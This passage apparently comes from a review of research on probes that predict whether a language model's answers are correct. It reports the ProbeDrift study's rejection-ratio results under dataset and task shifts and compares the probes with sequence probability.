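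The good rankings may reflect only which problems are hard, because the AUROC pools attempts at different problems, as in Bulut's example. The study also doesn't compare the transferred probes with token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they were worth training.

### Five degrees of shift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) present ProbeDrift, the most thorough test of answer-reading probes, in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and a few other open models. The test data include three datasets with short answers: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). Another three have longer answers: one of medical research questions and two of news articles to summarise.

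#### The rejection score

Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, supposes that a user throws away the answers with the lowest scores first. After each rejection, one works out the average correctness of the answers that remain. Averaging these figures over the whole process gives an area A, and the score compares it with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random)/(A_perfect − A_random)

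Take the first section's example of four scored questions, where the model knew the ones with the highest and third-highest scores. With all four answers, half are right. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answers one by one raises this to 2/3, lowers it to 1/2 and finally raises it to 1, so the average is 0.67. Perfect rejection would give 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, which average 0.79, and random rejection gives 0.5. The score is therefore

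(0.67 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57

Guessing has a PRR of 0, and a negative PRR means the scores do worse than guessing. Like AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so ProbeDrift measures discrimination and does not test calibration.

#### Results on short answers

For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of data, always with 1,800 examples. The second column below gives the training data for the test on TriviaQA. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three short-answer datasets:

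| Setting | Training data for TriviaQA | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| All other datasets | Nine question-answering and summarisation sets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarisation sets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
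| One dataset, different task | Summaries of chat conversations | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It needs no training, so its score doesn't depend on the training data. The middle-layer probe did slightly better than sequence probability on familiar data and much worse on all other data. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe did worse even on familiar data, scoring 0.58 against 0.64, and it scored between 0.11 and 0.35 on the rest.

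Other designs did no better. Stacey and colleagues compared eleven trained methods with sequence probability on short answers, using two models and four kinds of shift. A trained method scored higher in only one of the 88 comparisons, 0.59 to 0.57, and that method itself included sequence probability.

Probes trained on medical questions did worse on average than probes trained on summaries, although the medical questions belong to the same task as the test data. The settings therefore don't form a neat scale from easy to hard. The difference was largest on CoQA, where the medical probes scored 0.03 and the summary probes scored 0.33. One possible reason is that CoQA, LAMBADA and summarisation all give the model a passage to read. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes of task, subject, difficulty and answer length.

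The reported scores may also be slightly high by chance, since each comes from a single training run. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the tests five times on a smaller group of three datasets. When trained on one task and tested on another, the middle-layer probe averaged 0.22 across these repeats, compared with 0.30 in the original run. Quadrupling the training data on the same group raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

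ProbeDrift tests on trivia probes that were trained on other data, and the middle-layer probe's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.74 to between 0.33 and 0.48. It doesn't repeat the 2022 experiment, because in none of its settings are probes trained on trivia alone and tested on something else.

#### Results on long answers

Sequence probability cannot always replace a probe. On the three datasets with longer answers, it scored −0.01 for Llama, no better than guessing. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect the wording more than uncertainty about the facts. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 after a shift to unfamiliar data, where neither method worked well on long answers.

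Some of this failure may come from the grading. Stacey and colleagues mostly graded answers with AlignScore, a small model that estimates how well an answer agrees with a reference. When they used GPT-5 to grade both the training and the test answers on the medical research questions, a probe trained on a different task scored 0.46, against 0.69 for one trained on the same dataset. When AlignScore graded the same test, the GPT-5-trained probe from a different task scored 0.13, and the other GPT-5-trained probes scored close to or below zero. A probe can only learn the grading standard behind its training labels, and the two graders evidently disagree about which long answers are good.

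Srey and colleagues avoided part of the problem by splitting long texts into single factual claims. They trained probes on seven short-answer benchmarks and applied them to claims from texts about people, cities, books and other subjects. The probes kept some ability to detect false claims. For Qwen3-8B they were among the best methods on average, but for Gemma and Llama, untrained methods were often as good or better. On some subjects the probes performed close to chance.

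### What made probes more robust

The choice of layer mattered most. The final-layer probe scored only 0.09 lower than the middle-layer probe on familiar data, but fell below zero in two of the four shifted settings. Testing only on familiar data would therefore give little reason to prefer the middle layer. The largest model in the 2025 test showed the same pattern on mathematics.

More elaborate probes didn't help much, which suggests that a better architecture is unlikely to fix poor transfer. Stacey and colleagues found that most architectures transferred about equally well when they all read the middle layer, although linear probes did clearly worse when fitted in some ways. Srey and colleagues, who used linear probes by default, found that larger probes generally transferred worse.

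The studies agree less about what the probe should read. Srey and colleagues found that probes reading compact summaries, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens, kept more of their performance on new tasks than probes reading raw activations. In ProbeDrift, a probe that read only token probabilities was among the weakest. The two studies used different summaries, so their results may not conflict, but it is too early to recommend one kind of input.

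Activations still carry information about correctness on a new task. Stacey and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to TriviaQA activations, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the correctness of new trivia answers. The correlation was about 0.27 for models fitted to other data. Both were tested on the same activations, so the link between activations and correctness must differ from one kind of data to another.

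If so, a small amount of new training data may help more than a more sophisticated probe. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded answers were enough for reasonable performance on a familiar task, and that adding more brought modest gains.

Sequence probability can be used without any graded answers. Stacey and colleagues combined it with a probe, giving it more weight as a question's activations move away from the training data and using it alone beyond a certain distance. On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on all the other datasets, better than either the probe or sequence probability alone. In the three more distant settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability alone. The method therefore limits the harm from a bad probe but doesn't make the probe transfer.

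### Why earlier papers disagreed

Some earlier papers reported that probes transfer well, and others reported that they fail. Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers from 2024 onwards and found that no two used the same combination of new datasets. Just over half tested only one kind of shift, and positive results often came from artificial data. Many papers trained probes on a mixture that resembled the test data, and this was also the easiest kind of shift in ProbeDrift.

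The choice of baseline matters as much. Nearly half of the papers had no strong untrained baseline. Mahaut and colleagues found transfer encouraging when they compared probes with chance, while Orgad and colleagues, who compared them with the model's own logits, did not. Both can be right, because a transferred probe can beat chance and still do worse than the logits, which require no extra computation.

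That score is available only once the model has answered, however, so it can't replace P(IK).

### The same probe with and without the answer

One comparison in ProbeDrift tests the question of this section directly. Stacey and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on activations from different places in the text, averaging the results over two models and three datasets. The probe at the last token of the prompt has the same evidence as a P(IK) classifier:

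| What the probe reads | Same dataset | All other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | about 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Reading the answer improved the probes' performance but didn't reduce the share of it lost in transfer. When trained on all the other datasets, every probe kept roughly half of its original score.

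When the training data came from a different task, the probe at the last token of the answer did almost as badly as the one that had seen only the prompt. Averaging over the whole answer helped a lot, perhaps because the last token carries more information about the format of the task. Even then, the probe lost more than half its score. A P(IK) classifier would probably benefit from seeing the answer, but it would still have most of its trouble with new tasks.
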